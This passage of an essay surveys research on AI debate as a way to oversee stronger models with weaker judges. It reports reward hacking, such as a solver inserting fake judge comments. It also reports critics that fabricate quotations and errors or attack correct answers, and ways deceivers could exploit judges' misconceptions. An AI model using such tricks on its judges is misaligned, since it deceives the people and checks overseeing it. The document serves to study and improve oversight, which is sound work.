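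When debaters can choose their answers, training also makes the winning answer more common. Suppose a judge has a misconception, so the true answer wins only 30% of the time, or odds of 3 to 7. When both sides use the technique in the bottom row, the honest side's odds improve by half, to 4.5 to 7, and it wins 39% of the time. The false answer still earns more reward, so the debaters learn to give it. To reverse this, the technique would have to multiply the honest side's odds by more than 7/3, or about 2.3. So even if a technique favours the truth, training could still push debaters towards the misconceptions that are hardest to correct.

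### When nobody objects

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied training without an opponent. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered school maths questions, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou made it answer without showing its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low, and checked the results against a hidden answer key.

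Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. The original judge accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the answer key, the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate in this way. The model had learned to make more convincing mistakes because it was rewarded for convincing the judge.

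When instructed to work out the answer for itself, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%. Zhou suggests that a judge that considers the proposed answer first tends to anchor on it.

Committing to an answer first protects a judge from false corrections, but only if the judge can solve the problem. Otherwise, it can block honest corrections. Suppose a judge does as well on the canoe puzzle as the students Jones and colleagues tested, and accepts only answers that match its own. It will commit to the false answer, "the level rises", 81% of the time, and then accept that answer and reject the true one, whatever the debaters say.

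### Adding a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team tested whether an opponent reduces reward hacking. One copy of a Gemini model, the solver, wrote a solution to a competition maths problem. Another copy, the critic, argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker Gemini model, the judge, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge did not change during training, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

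The solver had no assigned side. The critic was in the position of an honest debater when the solver's answer was wrong, but of a deceptive one when the answer was right, because the critic could then win only by making the judge reject a correct answer.

| Source of the solver's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
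| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with the answer key:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The difference at the peak is only about two percentage points, and the answer-key figure comes from a single training run. The difference after the peak matters more because developers would use an AI judge mainly when they have no answer key, so they couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and they should stop training.

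Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of its solutions contained them. The judge also became less careful, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver did not learn to insert these comments, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

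*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had already reported more accurate verdicts after debate training. Its debaters had to defend the wrong answer to two-option questions half the time. The DeepMind experiment is closer to what Irving and colleagues hoped for, because the solver was free to tell the truth.

### Telling debaters to mislead

The DeepMind team also told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, though not always skilfully, and one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." Accuracy started much lower than usual but rose to a similar peak during training, because the solver gradually stopped following the instruction. The researchers suspect that it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a mistake.

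This supports the idea that debate can reward honesty, at least when true answers are easier to defend. They probably are in competition maths, where a wrong answer usually requires a mistake that a critic can point to. If a judge finds the false answer more natural, training to win could instead teach an honest solver to lie, though this is inferred from how the reward works and the experiment didn't test it. The researchers also call their test relatively mild, since they only instructed the model to mislead instead of starting with one that had learned to.

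In one version, the researchers told both debaters to mislead and weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge accepted them. The solver still became about as accurate as it did in an ordinary debate with the weakened judge.

The two roles probably turned out differently because only the solver could change its answer. A losing solver can switch to the correct answer, but a critic facing a correct solution has no true objection to make, so it gains nothing by being honest.

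### Critics that attack right answers

Even critics instructed to be honest learned to attack correct solutions. In most of the debate runs, the prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm a solution if it found no important flaw. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later. By the end, it behaved much like a critic told to argue against every solution.

Some of the critic's objections were useful, such as pointing out a step that the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These sometimes won a few of the judge's votes but rarely a majority. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and this easily swayed the judge.

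When the solver could rebut the critique, the weakened judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. But the solver also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic of misconduct.

The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The limit also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. For example, it would leave little room for a bridging analogy, since the book-on-a-table lesson takes 25 minutes in a classroom.

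Wells and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in an experiment that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares with its own. They also trained a solver and a critic on competition maths with a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to write harsh, unfounded critiques, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to say the solution looked correct in the first and condemn it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. This is close to a false correction, because training rewarded the critic for telling the judge that a right answer was wrong. These results come from a single run of each set-up.

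In its own account of the work, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team accepts that the critic may lie. It compares the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer, so users would never see the critic's arguments. Accepting a critic that may lie is reasonable if the aim is to produce an accurate solver, but it's less reassuring if people are supposed to read and judge the debates, because the critic would have had a great deal of practice at arguing against correct answers.

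When the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic only for saying whether a solution was correct, it learned to do this reasonably well. The slow progress mentioned earlier came when a critic also had to convince the judge, so the critic's problem wasn't only that it lacked a reason to be honest. Teaching techniques might help a critic convince the judge, but the experiment didn't try any.

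### Judges that check and judges that defer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied which AI judges benefit from a critic, without training any models. In each of five pairings, a stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed with the answer and gave its reasons. Unlike the DeepMind critic, this critic could win by agreeing with a correct answer.

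The table shows how much debate improved the judges' scores, which gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It also shows how often the judges did their own checking when they reached a correct verdict.

| Judge | Gain from adding a critic | Did its own checking without a critic | Did its own checking with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
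| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gain for Qwen3.5-35B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, but the pattern remained. The first three judges treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. The last two often just summarised it, and their critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. With only five pairings, it's hard to tell whether these differences or the models' general ability explain the pattern. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added maths problems and concluded that debate helps once the judge passes a certain level of ability.

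Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. When the critics themselves made mistakes, they also mostly endorsed wrong answers, especially on the logic puzzles, and seldom invented objections to right ones. The trained critics in the DeepMind experiment regularly invented such objections, perhaps because their reward never favoured agreement.

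Opus 4.5 was an exception among the judges that benefited from debate. Without hearing any arguments, it tended to reject too many right answers, and its largest change after debate was to accept more of them. AI judges therefore don't all err in the same direction, and a critic that always objects would persuade some more easily than others.

The three judges that benefited from debate gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind result, perhaps because DeepMind's critics had learned to bluff over thousands of training debates and Elasky and colleagues' critics had not. Rebuttals may become useful only after training has taught the critic to make bluffs that they can expose.

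### Mistakes that a jury shares

Carro and colleagues, whose own AI judges got mixed results from debate, describe theoretical work by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) on judges who make systematic errors, which could let dishonest debaters win. A systematic error repeatedly rewards the same trick, whereas random errors reward different arguments each time and tend to cancel out over many debates. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a jury of varied judges might help.

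In Zhou's experiment, a jury of three models from different families accepted an answer only if all three agreed. It still accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. Zhou argues that all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so one that looks plausible enough will convince them all.

But shared mistakes explain only part of this. The jury unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers after training, and Zhou calculated that it would have accepted about 497 even if the judges had made their mistakes independently, because each judge accepted so many wrong answers. The judges' mistakes could overlap more on a common misconception, because most members of a jury might start with the same false belief.

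### Do AI judges distrust common beliefs?

People often reject a truth because it sounds false, and an AI judge might also reject one because it sounds like a popular myth. Developers have spent years testing models on questions where the popular answer is wrong, so a model could have learned that popular answers are usually wrong.

The best-known test of this kind, *TruthfulQA* (2021), has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best early model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. By 2026, the small model in Zhou's experiment scored 89%. Some of that progress must come from knowing more facts, but a rule such as "reject whatever most people believe" would also raise the score. That rule works badly outside the test. If 90 of 100 common beliefs are true, a judge that rejects them all will be right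 only 10 times.

The wording of the answers also offers clues. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. In it, 25% of true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of false ones. A judge that had learned this pattern would tend to favour an answer that begins "No, that's a myth", even if the correction were false. Turner's result shows that a model could use such shortcuts, but not that any AI judge does. The test's creators responded with a new multiple-choice version.

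AI judges may learn the same lesson from ordinary text. People who call something "a common misconception" are usually trying to correct a real mistake, so the phrase is probably a good sign that what follows is true, but not in a debate where one side has to defend a falsehood. This is also an inference, and no published experiment appears to have measured whether AI judges reject true statements because they resemble myths.

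Zhou's TruthfulQA results are weak evidence that the judge was suspicious of common beliefs. The share of answers it accepted was 4.1 percentage points lower than the share that were truthful, so it must have wrongly rejected truthful answers that made up at least 4.1% of the total, and more if it also accepted some false ones. But the judge may just have been strict. Opus 4.5 rejected too many right answers to logic puzzles, where there were no common beliefs to distrust.

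A direct test would be to show an AI judge a mix of true and false common beliefs, with and without a sentence calling each belief a misconception. If the sentence lowers the judge's confidence in true beliefs as much as in false ones, the judge is responding to the label rather than the facts.

Debate training would probably find such a weakness quickly. The DeepMind team found that learning to convince a judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them, possibly because a judge tends to make the same mistakes on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If AI judges put too much trust in the word "misconception", a critic could use the word against any answer, even a true one, without knowing anything about the subject.

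## What can an honest debater do that a deceiver cannot copy?

A critic can call any answer a misconception, so the claim alone gives a judge little evidence. To be believed, an honest debater needs to do something that a deceptive one usually can't.

Suppose a judge gives a surprising claim a 20% chance of being true. The debater who argues for it is honest if it's true and deceptive if it's false. Honest debaters can produce a polished correction 90% of the time, and deceptive ones 80% of the time. Of 1,000 such claims, 200 are true and 800 are false. A polished correction comes with 180 of the true claims and 640 of the false ones. So when the judge sees a polished correction, the chance that the claim is true is 180 / 820, or about 22%.

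Suppose debaters can also offer a test that the judge can check, and that honest debaters pass it 80% of the time and deceptive ones 5%.

| What the judge sees | True claims | False claims | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished correction | 180 | 640 | 22% |
| Passed test | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| No passed test | 40 | 760 | 5% |

The same rule gives all three results:

odds after = odds before × (honest debaters' rate / deceptive debaters' rate)

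The odds that the debater is honest start at 1 to 4. A polished correction multiplies them by 90/80, or about 1.1, while a passed test multiplies them by 80/5, or 16.

More practice at presentation would hardly help honest debaters. Even if they produced a polished correction every time, seeing one would raise the chance that the claim is true only to 24%. What deceivers can do matters much more. If they learned to rig the test and passed it 20% of the time instead of 5%, a pass would raise that chance only to 50%, but a judge who didn't know about the rigging would still put it at 80%.

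### When silence is evidence

The bottom row of the table depends on the judge noticing that a debater has offered no test. Economists have studied a similar problem in markets where a seller can prove how good a product is or say nothing, but can't lie about it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both argued in 1981 that buyers should assume the worst about a silent seller, and that nearly every seller should therefore disclose.

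*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with a game. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or stays silent. A receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, and senders earn more for high ones.

If every sender stayed silent, receivers would guess 3, the average. Senders with a 4 or 5 would do better by reporting. Once they report, silence means 1, 2 or 3, so receivers guess 2, and senders with a 3 report as well. Silence then means 1 or 2, so senders with a 2 also have a reason to report. Only senders with a 1 have nothing to gain from reporting.

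The 212 students who played the game didn't reach full disclosure. Senders with a 3 reported it 89% of the time, but senders with a 2 reported it only 41% of the time. When senders stayed silent, receivers guessed 2.0 on average, although the true average was about 1.6. Because receivers were too trusting, a sender with a 2 gained almost nothing by reporting it. Telling players how often senders had reported each number improved their guesses. In another experiment, players learned the true number after every round and moved towards full disclosure.

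A debate judge may also be too forgiving when a debater offers no test, though the opponent can point out the omission. The judge should be more suspicious when an honest debater would probably have had a test to offer. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) links a receiver's scepticism to how much evidence the receiver expects the sender to have. If only 10% of honest debaters and 1% of deceptive ones could pass a test of some claim, a debater's not offering one would lower the chance that the claim is true from 20% to just 18.5%.

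Debaters can rarely prove their whole answer, but they may not need to. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) shows that little proof is enough when the decision maker knows that the speakers want opposite outcomes, because one of them always has a reason to correct a wrong conclusion. This is a theoretical argument for debate over consultancy. It assumes that the judge draws the right inference from what each side proves, but Jin and colleagues' receivers often failed at an easier version of that task.

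### Asking for evidence that is hard to select

A debater who never lies can still mislead by choosing what to show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a salesman who has a chart of one furnace model's lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the customer should wonder why the salesman picked that model and that measure.

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) works out which rules best protect a listener from this. In its model, each of five facts supports one of two answers, and the right answer is the one that more facts support. The speakers know all five facts and can't lie, but they have time to reveal only two between them.

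Suppose a single speaker reveals two of the five facts. If the listener accepts any two supporting facts, a speaker who has exactly two will win despite being wrong. This happens in 10 of the 32 possible arrangements of the facts. The listener can do better by dividing the facts in advance into two groups, one with facts 1, 2 and 3 and the other with facts 4 and 5, and requiring two supporting facts from the same group. A speaker with three supporting facts can always meet this requirement, because at least two of them must be in the same group. A speaker with only two can meet it in 4 of the 10 cases.

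The speaker is right in 16 of the 32 arrangements. Honest speakers pass in all 16 under either rule, while deceptive speakers pass in 10 of their 16 under the loose rule and 4 under the strict one. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the speaker is right by 1.6 under the loose rule and by 4 under the strict one. The strict rule requires no more evidence than the loose one, but it makes the evidence harder to cherry-pick.

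Glazer and Rubinstein also let two speakers reveal one fact each. The best rule produced the equivalent of 5 mistakes when they spoke at the same time and 3 when one answered the other. Under the rule that produced 3, only certain replies count. For example, if the opening speaker reveals fact 1, the second speaker wins only by revealing fact 2. If the second speaker can't, fact 2 must also support the opening speaker.

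People seem to have some sense that a debater's choice of evidence can reveal what evidence the debater lacks. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 62 students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, when an opponent proves that it has got worse in Amsterdam. The students had equally good evidence of improvement in Brussels, Manila, Cairo and Mexico City, but could use only one. Most (78%) chose Brussels, the city closest to Amsterdam. A reply about Manila might have suggested that they had no evidence of improvement in Europe.

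A judge can therefore count changing the subject against a debater. But even the best rule in this model fails in 3 of 32 arrangements, and real debaters can also lie.

### Letting the judge pick the case

When the judge picks the case, such as the height of Rowbotham's telescope, a deceiver cannot as easily prepare one favourable example or show only the attempts that worked.

However, this may not make the judge more accurate. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, gave each sender two cards numbered from 1 to 9. The hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. The sender always wanted the receiver to accept the hand, and said what both cards were, truthfully or not. The receiver saw one card and then accepted or rejected the hand. In some sessions the receiver picked which card to see, and in others the sender did.

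| | Receiver picked the card | Sender picked the card |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a bad hand with one card of 7 or more | 44% | 68% |
| Accepted a bad hand without such a card | 23% | 14% |
| Made the right decision overall | 78% | 77% |

Receivers who picked the card were harder to fool with one high card, but they more often accepted hands with no high card. When senders picked, they revealed their higher card 96% of the time, so a receiver who saw a 5 could infer that the other card was probably no higher. Receivers who picked the card themselves lost this information, because the 5 they saw might have been the lower card.

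A debate judge could get both kinds of information by asking each debater for their best example, then picking another. The judge would still need to know what makes an example useful. Pumice would be useless in the canoe puzzle because it floats. Picking the object also wouldn't stop a deceiver from adding water to the tank through a concealed tube.

### Predictions that both sides accept

Debaters who each write down their own predictions before a test can't reinterpret them afterwards or invent one for the opponent. Irving and colleagues proposed a similar rule for arguments. In their example of a debate about where to go on holiday, a debater who proposes Alaska, hears the case for Bali and then switches to Hawaii should lose, because by switching they concede that Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. But this rule also prevents an honest debater who notices a mistake from correcting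 it.

A deceiver can still make a prediction too vague to fail, such as "the level may change slightly". Asking for a probability prevents this, but the outcome then depends on how the judge scores the probabilities. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, which reports on debates between people about physics questions, describes a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the deceiver says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true, the deceiver wins 98% of the time.

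Barnes and Christiano therefore use a scoring rule that makes confident mistakes expensive. One such rule scores each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The average scores are then

honest debater: 0.98 × ln(0.98) + 0.02 × ln(0.02) ≈ −0.10

deceptive debater: 0.98 × ln(0.9999) + 0.02 × ln(0.0001) ≈ −0.18

The honest debater usually scores slightly worse but does better on average.

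Predictions are useful only if the two debaters' predictions differ. Suppose a debater takes the 25-kilogram, 10-litre rock out of the canoe, puts it on the poolside, and then lowers it to the bottom of the pool. Both sides expect the water level to fall when the rock leaves the canoe and to rise by 10 litres' worth when it goes into the pool, but they disagree about the size of the fall. The honest debater predicts 25 litres' worth. The deceptive debater claims that the level ends up higher than it began, so he must predict a fall of less than 10 litres' worth.

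A film of the second step would show the water rising, as the deceptive debater said. But both sides predicted this, so it leaves the judge's odds unchanged. Asking each side what it expects to happen, and by how much, exposes this trick. A debater can still blame a bad result on a leak or a crooked ruler, and sometimes the excuse is true.

### Letting the opponent repeat the test

An opponent who can repeat a demonstration can look for a hidden cause, such as the concealed tube, by changing one thing at a time. But a deceptive opponent can run the test badly and report that it failed. The judge then has two conflicting results and needs to see how the tests differed.

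In a written debate, calculations and programs are easier for the opponent to rerun than physical tests. The critics Elasky and colleagues studied could show that a program was wrong by giving an input on which it failed. The judge can work through the program on that input without trusting the critic. A correct program has no such input, so a deceptive critic has to invent one and risk being caught. But a program may still be wrong even if a critic finds no such input, since some mistakes appear only in rare cases.

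### Quotations that the judge can trust

Irving and colleagues pointed out that debate depends on evidence that nobody can fake. For example, two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin. In experiments with written debates, verified quotations have provided this kind of evidence.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge hadn't. Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge saw words taken exactly from the story in yellow. In each round, the two debaters together could reveal about 1.8% of an average story. The researchers left out questions that a sentence or two of the story could settle, so that the debaters had to argue about what their quotations meant.

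This prevented debaters from inventing passages, but not from quoting selectively. In consultancy, the researchers attributed 52% of the judges' mistakes to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent could supply the missing passage if they found it, but 46% of mistakes in debates happened because the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge ended the debate before the debaters could respond to the judge's final reasoning.

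In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues ran similar debates between AI models, with software that checked the debaters' quotations against the hidden story. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy weakens when judges can read the text themselves, so some of its benefit seems to come from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge reason. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where Elasky and colleagues report smaller gains.

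The 2023 experiment also provides little evidence about misconceptions. Because the stories were fictional, judges had no reason to favour either answer, and they began 91% of debates between 45% and 55% confident in each. A verified quotation can show what a text contains, but a judge with a misconception may not believe it.

### Breaking a dispute into small steps

A long argument gives a deceiver many places to hide a mistake. To counter this, Irving and colleagues propose letting the opponent narrow the dispute until only one small claim is left. They illustrate this with a debate about how many prime numbers are below a very large number.

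The method works the same way with small numbers. Suppose the deceptive debater claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six. The judge asks for a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. At least one count must be wrong, and the honest debater says which.

| Range in dispute | Deceptive debater's count | True count | How the deceptive debater divides it |
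|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1 to 8, 3 in 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9 to 12, 1 in 13 to 16 |
| 9 to 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9 to 10, 1 in 11 to 12 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 isn't |

The judge now only has to notice that 9 is 3 × 3. With about a million numbers, the debaters would need to split the numbers 20 times instead of 4, but the judge would still check only one. The deceptive debater has to put the extra prime somewhere, so putting it elsewhere would only have changed which number the judge checked.

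Choosing which step to dispute lets an honest debater defeat a lie that rests on a false step, but not an argument that is misleading as a whole even though every step is true. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round about which answer the steps support, so that the honest debater could dispute the inference from the steps to the answer.

Small steps also don't help if the judge has a misconception about the last one, as could happen in the canoe dispute.

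### Questioning a copy of the debater

In Barnes and Christiano's debates, dishonest debaters also made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers addressed this with a form of cross-examination that works only with AI. The system saves a copy of the debater at every statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what it meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked. If its answers conflict with the debater's later statements, the opponent can quote both to the judge.

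For example, the deceptive debater in the canoe dispute claimed that a 10-litre rock takes up 10 litres wherever it is. The honest debater could ask a saved copy how much water the rock pushes aside when it is in the canoe and when it is on the bottom. If the copy answers 10 litres for both, the water level shouldn't change, which contradicts the claim that it rises. If the copy gives a smaller figure for the canoe, "takes up" must have meant something other than "pushes aside" there.

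A debater who tells the truth can answer questions about a disputed statement by describing the same facts each time. A liar must either work out the false story in detail beforehand, which gives the opponent fixed claims to attack, or risk giving inconsistent answers. Human debaters can't be copied, so in some of the experiments a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answered instead.

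Cross-examination doesn't expose a consistent false story. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post objected that wrong beliefs come in sets, with each belief explaining away the problems of the others. A well-prepared deceiver could defend such a set without contradiction. Honest debaters can also contradict themselves over details, and a deceptive opponent can present such a slip as a lie.

### When nobody can find the mistake

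Some true claims are hard to test. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts are often justifiably 90% confident of something but unable to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from having seen many similar cases. In the worked example, 40 of the 200 true claims had not passed a test, and a judge who relied on the test would reject all 40.

The obfuscated arguments problem is harder, because the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano first explain it with a 617-digit number called RSA-2048. A computer can quickly prove that the number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. The deceptive debater nevertheless argues that it's prime, in two steps:

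1. It has no prime factor smaller than some number X.
2. It has no other prime factor larger than X.

At least one step must be false, but the honest debater can't say which, so dividing the steps further doesn't help. Anyone who could reliably tell which step is false could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range, and RSA encryption is secure only if this is impractical.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, who might see that checking for factors is much harder than following the honest proof. But they found they could build less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string.

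Their general recipe starts with a false conclusion and a related statement that has about a 50% chance of being true. The deceptive debater asserts that the statement is true and that, if it is, the conclusion follows. The first assertion is wrong if the statement is false, and the second is wrong if it's true. The debater then defends both assertions in the same way, which produces four claims with one mistake among them, then eight, and so on.

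After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. If only one is wrong, a judge who checks 100 at random has about a 90% chance of missing it. Refutation framing can't help the honest debater much either, because it begins by naming the mistake, and the honest debater can say only that there must be one somewhere.

A deceptive debater can say the same about a sound argument. Honest arguments in these physics debates were also long. Some had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano saw no reliable way for a judge to tell whether such an argument was sound or flawed.

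Another commenter suggested making both sides write out their full arguments before the debate, so that each could quote the other's and demand support for any step. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out. Writing everything out also gives up the main advantage of narrowing a dispute, which is that the judge never needs the whole argument.

### Estimating where the mistake is

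Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. It gives the debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and supports the answer with a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each claim is to be true, and how likely different combinations are.
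3. The prover picks a claim, says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and supports the claim with smaller ones.
4. They continue until a person can judge the claim directly.

At the end, the prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it was wrong, by an amount that depends on how far the estimate was from the person's verdict. Earlier rounds have similar gains and losses, which depend on whether the estimator's numbers are consistent from one round to the next.

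Suppose a dishonest prover offers four claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 75% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. The prover picks a claim at random and says that 75% is too low. If a person judged it now, the prover would gain 25 points when the claim was true and lose 75 when it was false:

average gain = 0.75 × 25 − 0.25 × 75 = 0

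The prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, so it can't exploit it. The estimator can still correctly say that the argument as a whole fails. In an ordinary debate, the honest debater would have had to identify the false claim and would usually have picked the wrong one.

If the claims are all true and the prover knows it, an estimator who still says 75% loses 25 points every time. Payoffs grow each round, so an honest prover who catches a bad estimate in a late round can make up for earlier losses.

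Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the protocol favours correct answers under certain conditions. One condition is that the honest prover can find an argument made up of smaller claims, all of which it can answer correctly. If the prover knows the answer only from experience and can't break it into such claims, the protocol doesn't help.

The argument must also be stable, meaning that slightly lower probabilities for the smaller claims don't greatly weaken the conclusion. Suppose that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. At least 10 of the 40 would have to be wrong for the drug to lose its majority. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of that happening is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together. But if a proof needs 100 steps and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof could be almost certain to fail. An estimator can therefore defeat a correct proof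 by expressing a little doubt about every step.

To block obfuscation, the protocol rejects all unstable arguments, including true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

Each claim must also divide into only a few smaller ones. The computation allowed to the estimator includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a dishonest prover may still win on a particular one. The conditions were also difficult to state correctly, and an early version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the six authors found and fixed.

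The protocol assumes the person's verdict in the last round is correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to future work. If a dispute about the canoe comes down to how much water a floating object pushes aside, and the judge firmly believes a wrong answer, the payments will reward the debater who argues for that answer. The protocol can narrow the dispute to the claim that decides it, but the honest debater still has to persuade the judge of the truth.
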